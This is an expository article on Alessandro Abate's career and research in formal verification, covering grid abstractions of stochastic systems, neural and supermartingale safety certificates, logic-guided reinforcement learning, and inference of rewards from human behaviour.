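# Alessandro Abate on formal verification and guaranteed safe AI

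## Abate's career and his early method: proving safety with a finite model

Alessandro Abate is a control engineer and computer scientist who works on mathematical proofs that a system will behave as required. His work bears on AI safety because he and his co-authors have extended such proofs to systems with learned parts. He and 16 others also wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees.

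Abate took his first degree at the University of Padova and his master's and doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate* page also lists research posts at Stanford University and SRI International, a Californian research institute, and an assistant professorship at TU Delft in the Netherlands. At Oxford he became Professor of Verification and Control and head of the Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV).

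Cambridge has since elected him to its Professorship of Control Engineering, effective 6 April 2026 (Cambridge University Reporter, *Vacancies, appointments, etc*, 2026). Several Oxford pages still list him as a professor there, probably because he is moving gradually. His Oxford college, St Hugh's, told its members that he would stay until the end of 2027 (*St Hugh's Fellow elected to the Professorship of Control Engineering at Cambridge University*, 2026).

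### What a proof of safety is about

Suppose a drone has to fly through gusty wind to a landing area without hitting anything. Its state at any moment consists of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. A model describes mathematically how that state changes over time, including the effects of chance and outside disturbances. It gives the drone's next state based on the current state, a command to the motors and a gust. If the probabilities of the next state, known or unknown, depend only on the current state and the chosen action, the model is a Markov decision process. A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that chooses an action in each situation.

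The specification states precisely how the drone must behave over time. It must reach the landing area within 64 time steps without entering an obstacle on the way. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced into the study of software. The drone's requirement becomes "no obstacle until the landing area", with a limit of 64 steps. Formal verification means proving that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification or, where chance plays a part, bounding the probability that the specification is violated. Even ten thousand simulated flights are only a sample of what the drone might do, whereas a proof covers every flight the model allows.

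But the theorem covers only what is in the model. The drone may still crash, even though the theorem is true, if real gusts are stronger than the modelled ones or if a rotor fails and the model doesn't include rotor failure.

### Cutting a continuous model into cells

Verification is a mature technology for finite models. Programs called model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, can work through every state and compute the probability that a specification holds. A drone's position and velocity vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states and no program can list them all. Abate's early method therefore uses abstraction, which replaces the model with a simpler, usually finite one whose difference from the original is bounded or otherwise accounted for.

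In *FAUST²*, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014) describe how their software of the same name works. It divides the continuous states into non-overlapping cells and picks one representative point in each. From each point, it computes the probability that the next state will fall in each cell. The cells and their probabilities make up a finite model, which a model checker can analyse. The last step is to correct the model checker's answer by an error bound.

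An error arises because the finite model treats every point in a cell as if it were the representative point. That does little harm if nearby points have similar futures. To measure how similar, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, a number *h* such that shifting the starting point by a distance *d* changes the probability density of the next state by at most *h* × *d*. Their bound on the error is then

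number of steps × *h* × largest cell diameter × volume of the state space.

Suppose only the drone's height matters and it ranges from 0 to 1. The volume is then 1, and a cell's diameter is its width. With 10 steps, a constant of 2 and cells 0.001 wide, the error is at most 10 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.02. If the model checker computes a 0.97 probability of staying safe, the probability in the original model is at least 0.95.

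That takes 1,000 cells. Three dimensions require a billion cells of the same width, and the guarantee is weaker because the diameter of a cube is its diagonal. With the same constant, the bound rises to about 0.035, and returning it to 0.02 takes some 5.2 billion cells. The drone's state has six dimensions. Choosing a policy as well doubles the bound and adds a term for dividing up the possible commands.

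To reduce the number of cells, FAUST² can start from a coarse grid and split only the cells with the largest local error until the total error falls below a limit the user sets. The demonstrations show that this was far from solving the problem. In a three-dimensional model of two rooms that share a cooling system, with a horizon of three steps, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues set the permitted error at 12 so that the grid would be coarse enough to see in a plot. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, an error of 12 guarantees nothing, and a useful limit would have required a much longer computation.

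### From the 2006 paper to StocHy

The theory behind this software goes back to a 2006 conference paper that Abate co-authored, *Reachability Analysis of Controlled Discrete-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. A stochastic hybrid system combines continuous quantities, discrete modes and chance. For example, the temperature of a room drifts at random, and drifts differently once somebody opens a window. Reachability analysis computes the probability that such a system will enter a given set of states. The conference, Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC), gave the paper its Test of Time award in 2024, according to OXCAV. In 2008 Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry set out a general class of these models in the journal *Automatica*, and a 2010 paper by Abate, Katoen, Lygeros and Prandini supplied the cell-by-cell approximation that FAUST² later automated. The field had grown to a few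 hundred articles by 2021, when Abate surveyed it with Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*.

The next tool, *StocHy* (Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate, 2019), kept the FAUST² method as an option and added a second method based on interval Markov decision processes, in which each transition has a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. The intervals include the uncertainty that the cells introduce, and the model checker uses the least favourable probabilities within them, so no separate error has to be subtracted at the end. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes this as treating the abstraction error as a lack of knowledge inside the model. He distinguishes it from randomness, such as the next gust of wind, which further observation cannot remove.

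Cauchi and colleagues tested both methods on a room whose carbon dioxide level and temperature had to stay within limits for 45 minutes. With 4,225 cells, the FAUST² method had an error of 0.900, too large for almost any computed probability to be useful, while the interval method had an error of 0.089. The interval method took about 81 minutes, compared with 55 for a faster version of FAUST² and 167 for the original.

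Cauchi and colleagues also applied the interval method to a system with 12 continuous dimensions, using 8,190 states and just under six hours of computing. The test system shrinks every coordinate to 0.8 of its value at each step before noise is added, and they credit this contraction for much of the scaling. They also asked how likely the system was to stay inside a box for ever. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the true probability is zero, and a tiny error around zero is little evidence that the tool would give useful guarantees on harder systems of the same size.

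Abate applied the same kind of analysis to very different systems. With Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, he used finite abstractions to model large populations of thermostatically controlled loads. These are appliances such as air conditioners, whose combined demand an electricity company may want to predict and shift. He has also worked on max-plus-linear systems, which describe the timing of events that must wait for the last of several others, such as the departure of a connecting train. The University of Oxford's *Professor Alessandro Abate* page lists a 2021 paper on versions of these systems in which the delays are known only to lie within intervals.

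### When nobody knows the wind

FAUST² and StocHy need the exact probability distribution of the noise, which nobody has for real wind. Abate had already worked with Sofie Haesaert and Paul Van den Hof on systems whose dynamics are only partly known. They used Bayesian statistics to combine prior knowledge with measurements and calculate how confident one can be that a system meets its specification. In *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021) instead address systems with known dynamics but unknown noise. AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, chose the work as its Distinguished Paper for 2022.

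Their drone follows a linear equation in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the present state, plus another matrix times the command, plus a known drift, plus a random gust. They divide the states into cells as before, but each action now aims at the centre of one cell. An action is available in a given cell only if, from every point of that cell, some permitted command would take the drone exactly to the target in still air. Where the drone lands then depends on the gust and not on where in the cell it started, so the calculation no longer includes the cell-width error of FAUST². Cell size still matters, because an action is less likely to be available in a large cell.

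The remaining uncertainty comes from the gusts. Badings and colleagues take *N* recorded or simulated gusts, add each to the point the drone is aiming at, and count how many of the resulting points land in a particular cell. With few samples, the fraction that land there can be a badly wrong estimate of the transition probability, so they compute an interval using a technique from optimisation called the scenario approach. The lower end is the probability at which that many hits or more would have a chance of only β/2*N*; the upper end is the probability at which that many or fewer would have the same chance. The interval contains the true probability with confidence of at least 1 − β, whatever the distribution of the gusts. They chose β = 0.01. On their formula, 25 hits in 100 samples give an interval from about 0.11 to 0.44, while 3,200 hits in 12,800 samples give one from about 0.23 to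 0.27.

The intervals again form an interval Markov decision process. An extended version of PRISM finds the policy with the highest worst-case probability of success. If that probability is below the target, the program doubles the number of samples and tries again.

The target for the drone was a 0.75 probability of arriving safely. The model had 25,515 cells and between 9 and 24 million transitions, depending on the number of samples. Working out the available actions took 15 minutes and only had to be done once. With 3,200 or more samples, the method guaranteed the target under heavy turbulence, and each round with 3,200 samples took about five and a half minutes. The policy sent the drone through a short, narrow passage between obstacles in light turbulence and along a longer, safer route in heavy turbulence.

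To test the benefit of the intervals, Badings and colleagues built a second model from the plain fractions and ran both policies in 10,000 simulated flights. The second model's policy performed far worse than that model predicted. The policy built with the intervals performed better than its guarantee at every sample size.

Two other test systems gave similar results. In a two-room heating problem with 35,721 cells, more samples again gave better guarantees, but the model grew to as many as 218 million transitions. On a one-room version, the sampling method gave answers close to those of StocHy, which had the advantage of being given the noise distribution, and took seconds where StocHy took 45 minutes. In a spacecraft docking problem with ten times the usual noise, the sampling method guaranteed a 0.62 probability of success and achieved 0.65 in simulation. A competing sampling method from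 the toolbox SReachTools predicted 0.40 and achieved 0.19, partly because its controllers fix all their commands in advance and cannot react to a disturbance.

The guarantee has several weaknesses. The 99% confidence applies to each interval separately, but the guarantee for a model with millions of transitions requires all the intervals to hold at once. Setting a much smaller β for each interval would fix this, and the intervals widen only slowly as β shrinks. A more serious problem is that Badings and colleagues assign probability zero to any cell that no sample reached, so the model omits gusts too rare to appear in the data. They also assume that the samples are independent and that their distribution stays the same throughout the flight, which would be false if a storm were building. The method handles only linear dynamics; they left nonlinear systems and systems with uncertain dynamics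 to later work.

### How far the tools reach

Researchers who build such software compare it on shared problems in a "friendly competition" attached to the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) collects the results for stochastic models, which show that the tools are dependable on two-dimensional problems but erratic on seven-dimensional ones. IntervalMDP.jl, a newer tool of the same kind as StocHy, used 441 cells and took less than five seconds to find a policy that gets a patrol robot on a flat surface to its target with a guaranteed probability averaging 99.99%.

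The next test of the same tool was a model of a building with seven state variables, in which one room had to stay within half a degree of 20 °C for six time steps. The computation used 4.9 million cells and took more than two hours. The guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success was below one in ten billion and the upper bound was close to 1, so the true probability remained almost entirely unknown. For a seven-dimensional vehicle model, the computation took about 31 hours and the guaranteed probability was exactly zero, because no grid cell lay wholly inside the target area and so none could count as having reached it.

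Another tool, SySCoRe, however, guaranteed a probability of up to 0.973 on the seven-dimensional building in 71 seconds. It first reduced the building to a two-dimensional model, then divided that model into cells. The reduction relies on an approximate similarity relation, a concept that Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate developed in 2017. The relation bounds how much the outputs and probabilities of two models can differ, and it allows a policy for the small model to be converted into one for the large model. Abate and colleagues note that the competing teams had implemented different versions of the building's equations, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, the gap between 0.973 and almost nothing is too wide for the grid alone to explain, and it suggests that finding structure in a system can matter more than computing power.

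Not every system has a small finite model. Abate names scale as the main weakness of the approach, because the algorithms either take a long time to produce a small abstraction or quickly produce one too large to handle. He recommends finite abstractions only where they suit the problem. In much of his later work, he looks for certificates, which are functions that prove a specification directly on the original model, without using cells.

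## Neural networks trained as proofs of safety

Abate turned to certificates because finite models grow rapidly with a system's dimension, and certificates might avoid this problem. His approach, set out in *Neural Proofs*, combines a proof rule with a certificate. The proof rule is a list of conditions on a function, chosen so that the specification must hold if any function meets them. The certificate is a function that meets them, and finding one is the hard part. A rule can serve a whole class of systems, but its conditions involve the system's dynamics, so each new system needs its own certificate.

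### Rules for stability, safety and termination

The best-known rule comes from control theory and is used to prove stability. A pendulum with friction is stable around its lowest point because it settles back there after a small push. One proves stability by finding a Lyapunov function, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else in the region of interest, and decreasing along every path the system can take. In a model that moves in steps, decreasing means that *V*(next state) < *V*(current state). In a continuous-time model, it means that the rate of change of *V* is negative.

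*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) defines a barrier function, which proves that a system is safe, as a function *B* that is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. Wherever *B* is zero or more, its rate of change must be at least −α(*B*), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. *B* may therefore fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as *B* approaches zero. The system can never cross into the negative region, which contains all the unsafe states.

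Computer scientists use a similar idea, the ranking function, to prove that a program stops. The function is never negative and drops by at least a fixed amount at every step until the program ends. If it starts at 10 and drops by at least 0.5 each time, the program takes no more than 20 steps.

Under these rules, a valid certificate proves that the system meets its specification, but failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

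### Guessing and checking

Engineers have usually built Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the physical energy of the system. Abate and his co-authors automate the search for these functions with counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop that Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed for writing programs. A learner proposes a candidate function that meets the Lyapunov conditions at a finite set of sample points. A verifier then either proves that the candidate meets them everywhere or returns a point where it fails. The verifier is usually an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied.

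One round is easy to follow with a quadratic function in place of a network. Suppose a system has two state variables, *x* and *y*, which change at each step to

*x*′ = 0.5*x* + *y*,  *y*′ = 0.5*y*.

The learner has two samples, (1, 0) and (1, −1), and proposes *V* = *x*² + *y*². From (1, 0) the system moves to (0.5, 0), and *V* falls from 1 to 0.25. From (1, −1) it moves to (−0.5, −0.5), and *V* falls from 2 to 0.5. The candidate passes at both samples, so the verifier uses the solver to search for any point other than the origin where *V* does not fall. The solver finds (1, 1), from which the system moves to (1.5, 0.5) and *V* rises from 2 to 2.5.

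The learner adds (1, 1) to its samples and tries again. Since *y* halves at every step, giving it more weight helps, and the new candidate is *x*² + 4*y*². At (1, 1) this falls from 5 to 3.25, and the solver finds no counterexample. The drop in one step is 0.75*x*² − *xy* + 2*y*², which equals (0.5*x* − *y*)² + 0.5*x*² + *y*² and is positive everywhere except at the origin. The system is therefore stable, and the proof covers every state, not only the samples used to find the candidate.

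When the candidate is a neural network, the learner trains it instead of solving for a few coefficients. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a loss function with two penalties, one for samples where *V* is negative and one for samples where it is rising. *V* is zero at the equilibrium because the network has no constant terms and its activation functions are zero at zero. After training, the verifier turns the network into a formula and uses the solver to search the region for a point where *V* is not positive or not falling.

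That query takes a lot of computation, because the formula grows with the network and may contain exponentials or trigonometric functions. The solver dReal can handle such functions, but only within a small numerical tolerance. This tolerance causes problems at the equilibrium, where *V* and its rate of change are both zero. Edwards and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium when they use dReal for stability, so the proof does not cover behaviour inside that ball.

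### What FOSSIL can prove

In 2021, Abate, Ahmed, Edwards, Giacobbe and Peruffo released the first version of their software FOSSIL, which produced Lyapunov and barrier functions for continuous-time systems. FOSSIL 2.0 covers seven kinds of specification, including reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe area and then staying near the target forever. It can also train a controller together with the certificate. Edwards and colleagues applied it to an inverted pendulum with two control inputs, and in 50 seconds it produced a controller and a two-function certificate. The certificate proves that, under this controller, a state starting anywhere in a square of side 4 reaches a square of side 0.2 and then remains within one of side 0.4, without ever leaving a square of side 6.

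On four problems from the original test suite, the new version did about as well as the old one at finding Lyapunov functions and much better at finding barrier functions. For one barrier problem, the old version succeeded in one run out of ten and took 100 seconds, while the new one succeeded every time and took 7 seconds on average.

Edwards and colleagues ran FOSSIL 2.0 ten times on each of 17 benchmarks, with different random starting weights. It succeeded in all ten runs on 12 benchmarks and in nine on another four. Average times ranged from 0.2 to 124 seconds. But 16 of the systems had only two or three state variables, and no certificate network had more than 20 neurons. The remaining system, with eight variables, had the lowest success rate (70%) and the longest average time.

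On a three-variable problem about which starting states lead back to equilibrium, an average run took 42 seconds, of which training took 0.03 seconds and verification took nearly all the rest. The loop is also not guaranteed to end. Edwards and colleagues stopped it after 25 rounds, or 100 for the two specifications that need a pair of functions, and counted unfinished runs as failures.

### When chance plays a part

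A gust of wind can push a drone the wrong way even under a good controller, so requiring a function to fall at every step is too strict. Certificates for random systems constrain the function's average instead. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Suppose a non-negative function of the state is a supermartingale, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and starts at 0.02. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%. To see why, suppose each run stops when it reaches an unsafe state. The function's average across runs can't rise above 0.02, but it would if 3% of runs reached an unsafe state, because those runs would end at a value of at least 1 and the rest could not be negative.

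This rule goes back to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) extends it from safety to every specification in linear temporal logic, including "visit the charging station infinitely often". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency part-funded the work under its Safeguarded AI programme. The method uses one function to bound the probability that the system ever leaves a chosen region, and one or more others to prove that the specification holds with probability 1 as long as the system stays there. The probability that the system meets the specification is then at least the probability that it never leaves the region.

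Abate and colleagues use the running example of a gambler who wins one coin with probability 0.51, loses one with probability 0.49, and stops when the coins run out. Starting with 10 coins, the gambler goes broke with probability (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.670. To prove a lower bound on this, they consider only the region below 50 coins. The distance to 50 shrinks by 0.02 per round on average, so the gambler must eventually either go broke or reach 50. A supermartingale gives an upper bound of about 0.38 on the probability of reaching 50, so the gambler goes broke with probability at least 0.62. Raising the limit to 100 coins improves the lower bound to 0.66, and raising it to 200 gives 0.6702.

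The decomposition applies directly only to specifications that do not depend on any finite initial part of the system's behaviour. This includes "visit the target infinitely often" but excludes "reach the target at least once", since the only visit might come at the start. To handle the excluded specifications, Abate and colleagues attach to the model a finite-state machine that records how much of the requirement the system has met. "Reach the target" then becomes "be in the machine's accepting state infinitely often". Applying the same method to the negation of a specification gives an upper bound on the probability that the system meets the original.

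They also prove that a suitable region always exists. For finite systems it gives the exact probability, and for others it comes as close as one likes. To find the functions, their program searches among polynomials using the SMT solver Z3. For the gambler, polynomials of degree 2 gave a lower bound of 0.380 in under 9 seconds, and degree 5 gave 0.621 in 88 seconds. These certificates are not neural networks, but Abate and colleagues expect the rule to work with machine learning too.

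Neural networks had already served as certificates for programs that make random choices. In *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs* (2021), Abate, Giacobbe and Roy trained them on recorded runs of a program to act as ranking functions that fall by a fixed amount on average. A solver then checked the trained network against the source code. Such a certificate proves that the program stops with probability 1 and that its expected running time is finite.

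### The same loop for controllers and abstractions

Abate had used counterexample-guided synthesis before he applied it to neural networks. DSSynth (2017), a tool he built with colleagues including Daniel Kroening and Elizabeth Polgreen, designs digital controllers for physical machines. A controller that is stable in theory may become unstable on a cheap chip that rounds its numbers, so DSSynth accounts for the rounding during verification. CEGIS(T), a 2018 method by several of the same researchers, helps synthesize programs that contain unusual constants. Ruling out only the constant 7 may leave thousands of others to try, so CEGIS(T) uses a solver to find a more general constraint, such as "the constant must exceed 100".

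The loop can also build abstractions. In *Neural Abstractions* (2022), Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe train a network to imitate a system's nonlinear dynamics and use a solver to prove a bound on the error. They treat the error as an outside disturbance, so if the network with this disturbance is safe, the original system is too. Their networks are linear within each of a finite number of regions, so existing tools can analyse them.

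*Bisimulation Learning* (2024), by Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, instead presents a method that learns to sort a very large or infinite set of states into a few classes. The classes form a small model with the same behaviour as the original, apart from how long the system stays within each class. To prove this, the method learns a ranking function for each class along with the sorting rule, and a solver checks both. Unlike the uniform grids of Abate's early work, the classes are based on the system's behaviour, so their number need not grow with its dimension.

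### The cost of checking every state

Certificates remove the need for a finite model, but their conditions must still be checked over the whole state space. Henzinger and colleagues argue that the computation needed to find and check a certificate grows exponentially with dimension, and that most of it is wasted because a system visits only a tiny part of its state space. They propose checking the certificate while the system is running, over the states it could reach in the next few moments. A warning then comes early enough to trigger a backup, provided that each check finishes before the next observation is due. The method requires a reliable backup, and it cannot guarantee before deployment that the system will never need it.

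Abate's group has continued to prove safety in advance while trying to reduce the computation required. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace the SMT solver with linear bounds. They divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Within each piece, they bound every neuron's output between two linear functions and carry these bounds through the network. They bound the network's gradient and the system's dynamics in the same way. If the bounds satisfy the barrier conditions, so does the network. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the piece and tries again, so it uses small pieces only where the conditions are narrowly met or narrowly violated.

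Vertovec and colleagues compared this method with dReal on four trained networks. It verified all four, in 1.7, 5.8, 25 and 145 seconds. dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the first two and timed out on the others. The largest network had 512 neurons, many times more than the networks in the FOSSIL 2.0 tests. This is strong evidence that network size need no longer be the main obstacle, but the systems had only two to four state variables. The hardest case took 36 minutes and more than three million pieces, so the computation required still grows with the number of state variables.

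A companion paper, *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec, Fabiano, Laurenti and Abate, 2025), applies similar bounds to networks that approximate a system's dynamics. It reduces the computation needed to certify neural abstractions by replacing the solver's search with local linear models with proven error bounds.

Much larger systems can be verified when they consist of many similar parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which comes from outside Abate's group, certifies a line of 50 vehicles, a formation of 20 drones and an electricity network with 50 inverters. Each simulated system has roughly 100 to 150 state variables in total. The certified property is string stability, which means that a disturbance such as sudden braking does not grow as it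 passes down the line.

Each vehicle or drone has its own small certificate, with a limit on how strongly its neighbours can affect it. Vehicles with the same dynamics and the same position in the pattern of connections can share a certificate, so Zhou and colleagues verify only one of each kind. Verification took 41 seconds for 10 vehicles and 47 seconds for 50, and the whole process for 50 vehicles took about 18 minutes. Training and verifying every vehicle separately did not finish within four hours. The method saves time only when many parts are alike, so a single robot with 100 different joints would gain little. String stability is also a weaker requirement than never colliding.

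### Replacing the proof with statistics

All these methods need a model, or at least reliable bounds on the model's error. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (2025), Rickard, Abate and Margellos use neither a model nor a solver. They draw starting states at random, record the system's path from each, and train a network to meet the certificate's conditions along those paths.

Their barrier function is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. It may rise over time, but only slowly. If its highest starting value is 0, its lowest unsafe value is 1 and the system runs for 100 steps, the function must rise by less than 0.01 per step so that it cannot reach 1 before the run ends.

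Rickard and colleagues bound the probability that the certificate will fail on a new path. If a certificate were fixed in advance and failed on at least 1% of paths, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing 459 independent tests. But a trained network has been fitted to its test paths, so passing them is weaker evidence. The researchers correct for this by identifying a small subset of the paths that would have produced the same certificate on its own. The other paths can then count as fresh tests. A smaller subset gives a better guarantee, and the bound does not automatically get worse as the system's dimension grows. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the guarantee to systems that move continuously but are observed only at separate moments.

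The guarantee is much weaker than a proof, because it allows a small share of starting states to fail without identifying which. If the system has no randomness, a drone that crashes from one starting point will crash from it every time, and an adversary could look for that point. There is also a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative and the stated bound is wrong. In return, the guarantee no longer requires the right equations for the drone, though it does require that future flights start from the same distribution as the recorded ones and that the drone does not change.

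## Telling a learning agent what to do, in logic and in rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can. The agent needs no model of the system, but somebody has to choose the rewards, and it is easy to choose badly. For example, a robot that earns a point for every moment at a charging station may never leave it. Abate, Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig and Daniel Kroening developed a way to generate rewards automatically from a specification in temporal logic. Abate also worked with Joar Skalse on what can go wrong when a machine infers rewards from human behaviour.

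### From a formula to rewards

Suppose a robot on a grid of 100 cells must visit A, then B, and never enter C. What it should do next depends on both its position and whether it has already visited A. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening track this history with an automaton, the kind of finite-state machine that Abate later used with supermartingale certificates. The automaton for this task has four states. It starts in "looking for A", moves to "looking for B" when the robot reaches A, and moves to "done" when the robot reaches B. If the robot enters C at any time, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there.

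The learner combines the robot's cell with the automaton's state, which gives 100 × 4 = 400 combined states. If A lies to the west and B to the east, a robot in a cell between them should go west while looking for A and east while looking for B. A learner that saw only the cell would have to use the same rule in both situations. The learner earns one point for every step on which the automaton is in the "done" state, and zero otherwise.

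Some tasks never end, such as "keep visiting both A and B". In these tasks, once the robot has been rewarded for visiting A, it gets no more reward there until it has also visited B, so it cannot collect reward by waiting at A. Hasanbeig and colleagues tested a task of this kind, in which the agent also had to avoid C, on a grid of 25 cells. Their automaton had three states, giving 75 combined states, and the agent learned the task in 50 iterations. An earlier method with a larger automaton had 150 combined states and took 600 iterations.

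A program can build a suitable automaton from any formula in linear temporal logic. The agent only has to recognise when it is in A, B or C and update the automaton accordingly. It does not need to know any transition probabilities.

### What the proof covers

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove two theorems for systems with finitely many states and actions. The first is that if some policy satisfies the formula, their algorithm will find such a policy in the limit. This guarantee is limited because they count any policy with a nonzero probability of success as satisfying the formula. The second, stronger theorem is that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

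Both results require the agent to try every action in every combined state infinitely often, so they give no bound on the probability of failure after a million steps of training. They also require a suitable discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.9, and the robot can take a five-step route that succeeds 80% of the time or a ten-step route that always succeeds. The short route scores 0.8 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.47 and the long one 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the learner prefers the riskier route. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest discounting only on steps that give a reward, which removes the penalty for taking longer.

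Even this may not give exactly the best policy, because a run can collect some reward and then fail, for example by reaching B and later entering C. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) adapts a bound by Voloshin and colleagues on the resulting loss. For a discount factor γ, the loss in success probability is at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest average number of rewards that any policy collects in its failed runs. If that number is 1 and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most about two percentage points.

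The word "certified" in the 2019 title refers to an estimate of the highest achievable probability of success, which the algorithm computes while it learns. The algorithm bases this estimate on counts of how often each action leads to each next state. The estimate becomes exact only in the limit, although on two test grids it matched the answer from the model checker PRISM. FOSSIL's certificates, by contrast, are valid as soon as a solver has checked them.

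For continuous states, Hasanbeig and colleagues train a separate neural network for each state of the automaton. The theorems and the calculation of the success probability no longer apply. Only experiments support this version, including one in which a simulated Mars rover carries out a mission on a map made from satellite images. Engineers who have a model of the system could still try to verify the trained policy.

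### Limiting risk during training

Even if a robot's policy is safe by the end of training, the robot can fall off a cliff while learning it. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) adds a second, pessimistic learner that limits which actions the first can try. Before each move, the second learner estimates the probability that an action will lead to an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming the agent makes the worst choices afterwards. It blocks any action whose estimated risk reaches a threshold set by the user. In an unfamiliar state, it looks as far ahead as it can and permits only the least risky action. As the agent gains experience there, it looks less far ahead and permits more actions.

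The restriction requires the agent to know its own state and to see which states within a fixed distance are unsafe. The agent also needs an initial belief, which may be wrong, about how its actions move it. In a test on a slippery grid, the agent could see two cells ahead and initially believed that every move would succeed, although 15% of moves went in a random direction. Over 500 training episodes, 36.48% ended in an unsafe cell without the restriction and none did with it. In a difficult version of the game Pacman, the restriction cut the failure rate over 20,000 episodes from 52.69% to 10.77%.

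The Pacman result shows that the method reduces risk but does not remove it. The threshold limits the estimated risk of each action but does not bound the total risk of training. The grid test used a very permissive threshold of 0.82, which Hasanbeig and colleagues chose for illustration. They recommend a more conservative value when the environment is unknown.

### Unknown tasks and unfamiliar instructions

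Sometimes a designer cannot write the formula because nobody knows which steps lead to the reward. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) infers the automaton instead. It records the order in which the agent encounters objects, builds a small automaton that fits these records, and gives the agent extra reward for finding something new. On one task in a 100-state world based on Minecraft, it learned a successful policy in 40 episodes on average, while DQN, a standard deep-learning method, ran out of time. On simple tasks that only required reaching one region, both methods were about equally fast. An inferred automaton describes what has led to reward so far, so it can guide learning but cannot replace a specification of what the designer wants.

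DeepLTL addresses the opposite case, in which the agent must follow many formulas, including ones not seen in training. Jackermeier and Abate train a single policy on random sequences of things to reach and things to avoid. When given a new formula, the program builds its automaton, lists the sequences that would satisfy it, and follows the one with the highest value by the agent's own estimates. On six complex tasks in which a simulated robot moved among coloured zones, success rates ranged from 90% to 98%, compared with 85% to 89% for GCRL-LTL, the stronger overall of two earlier methods. On one of these tasks, the average successful run took 303 steps, compared with 452 for GCRL-LTL. Training discounts every step to favour speed, so DeepLTL does not guarantee the highest probability of success.

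Newer work has shown limits to this generalisation. On four harder tasks in the same environment, DeepLTL succeeded 9% of the time, while GenZ-LTL, introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), succeeded 95% of the time. Abate and Jackermeier have continued their work in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026), written with Giuseppe De Giacomo and others.

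### Inferring rewards from what people do

Few people could write a formula for everything they want. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring the reward from a person's behaviour, which requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. AAAI gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award in 2023.

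They analyse three common behavioural models. Under optimality, the person always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the person takes better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to *e*^(β × value), where value means long-run reward and β measures consistency. If β is 1 and two actions are worth 2 and 1, the person chooses the better one about 73% of the time. Under maximal causal entropy, the person seeks reward but also places some value on acting unpredictably.

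Let *f* be the learner's model of how the person behaves and *g* the way the person really behaves, each mapping a reward function to a policy. A person with true reward *R* follows the policy *g*(*R*), and a learner with unlimited data finds some reward *R*′ for which *f*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*). For *f* to be robust to *g*, Skalse and Abate require every such *R*′ to be equivalent to *R*. They also require that the learner would find a reward equivalent to *R* if *f* were correct, and that *g* never produces a policy that *f* cannot produce.

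"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The answer depends heavily on which meaning one chooses:

| Learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; the ranking is uncertain even if the model is correct |
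| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

The Boltzmann model is thus quite robust if the machine finds an optimal policy for the inferred reward. In practice, training often ends with an imperfect policy, and choosing well among such policies depends on how the reward ranks them.

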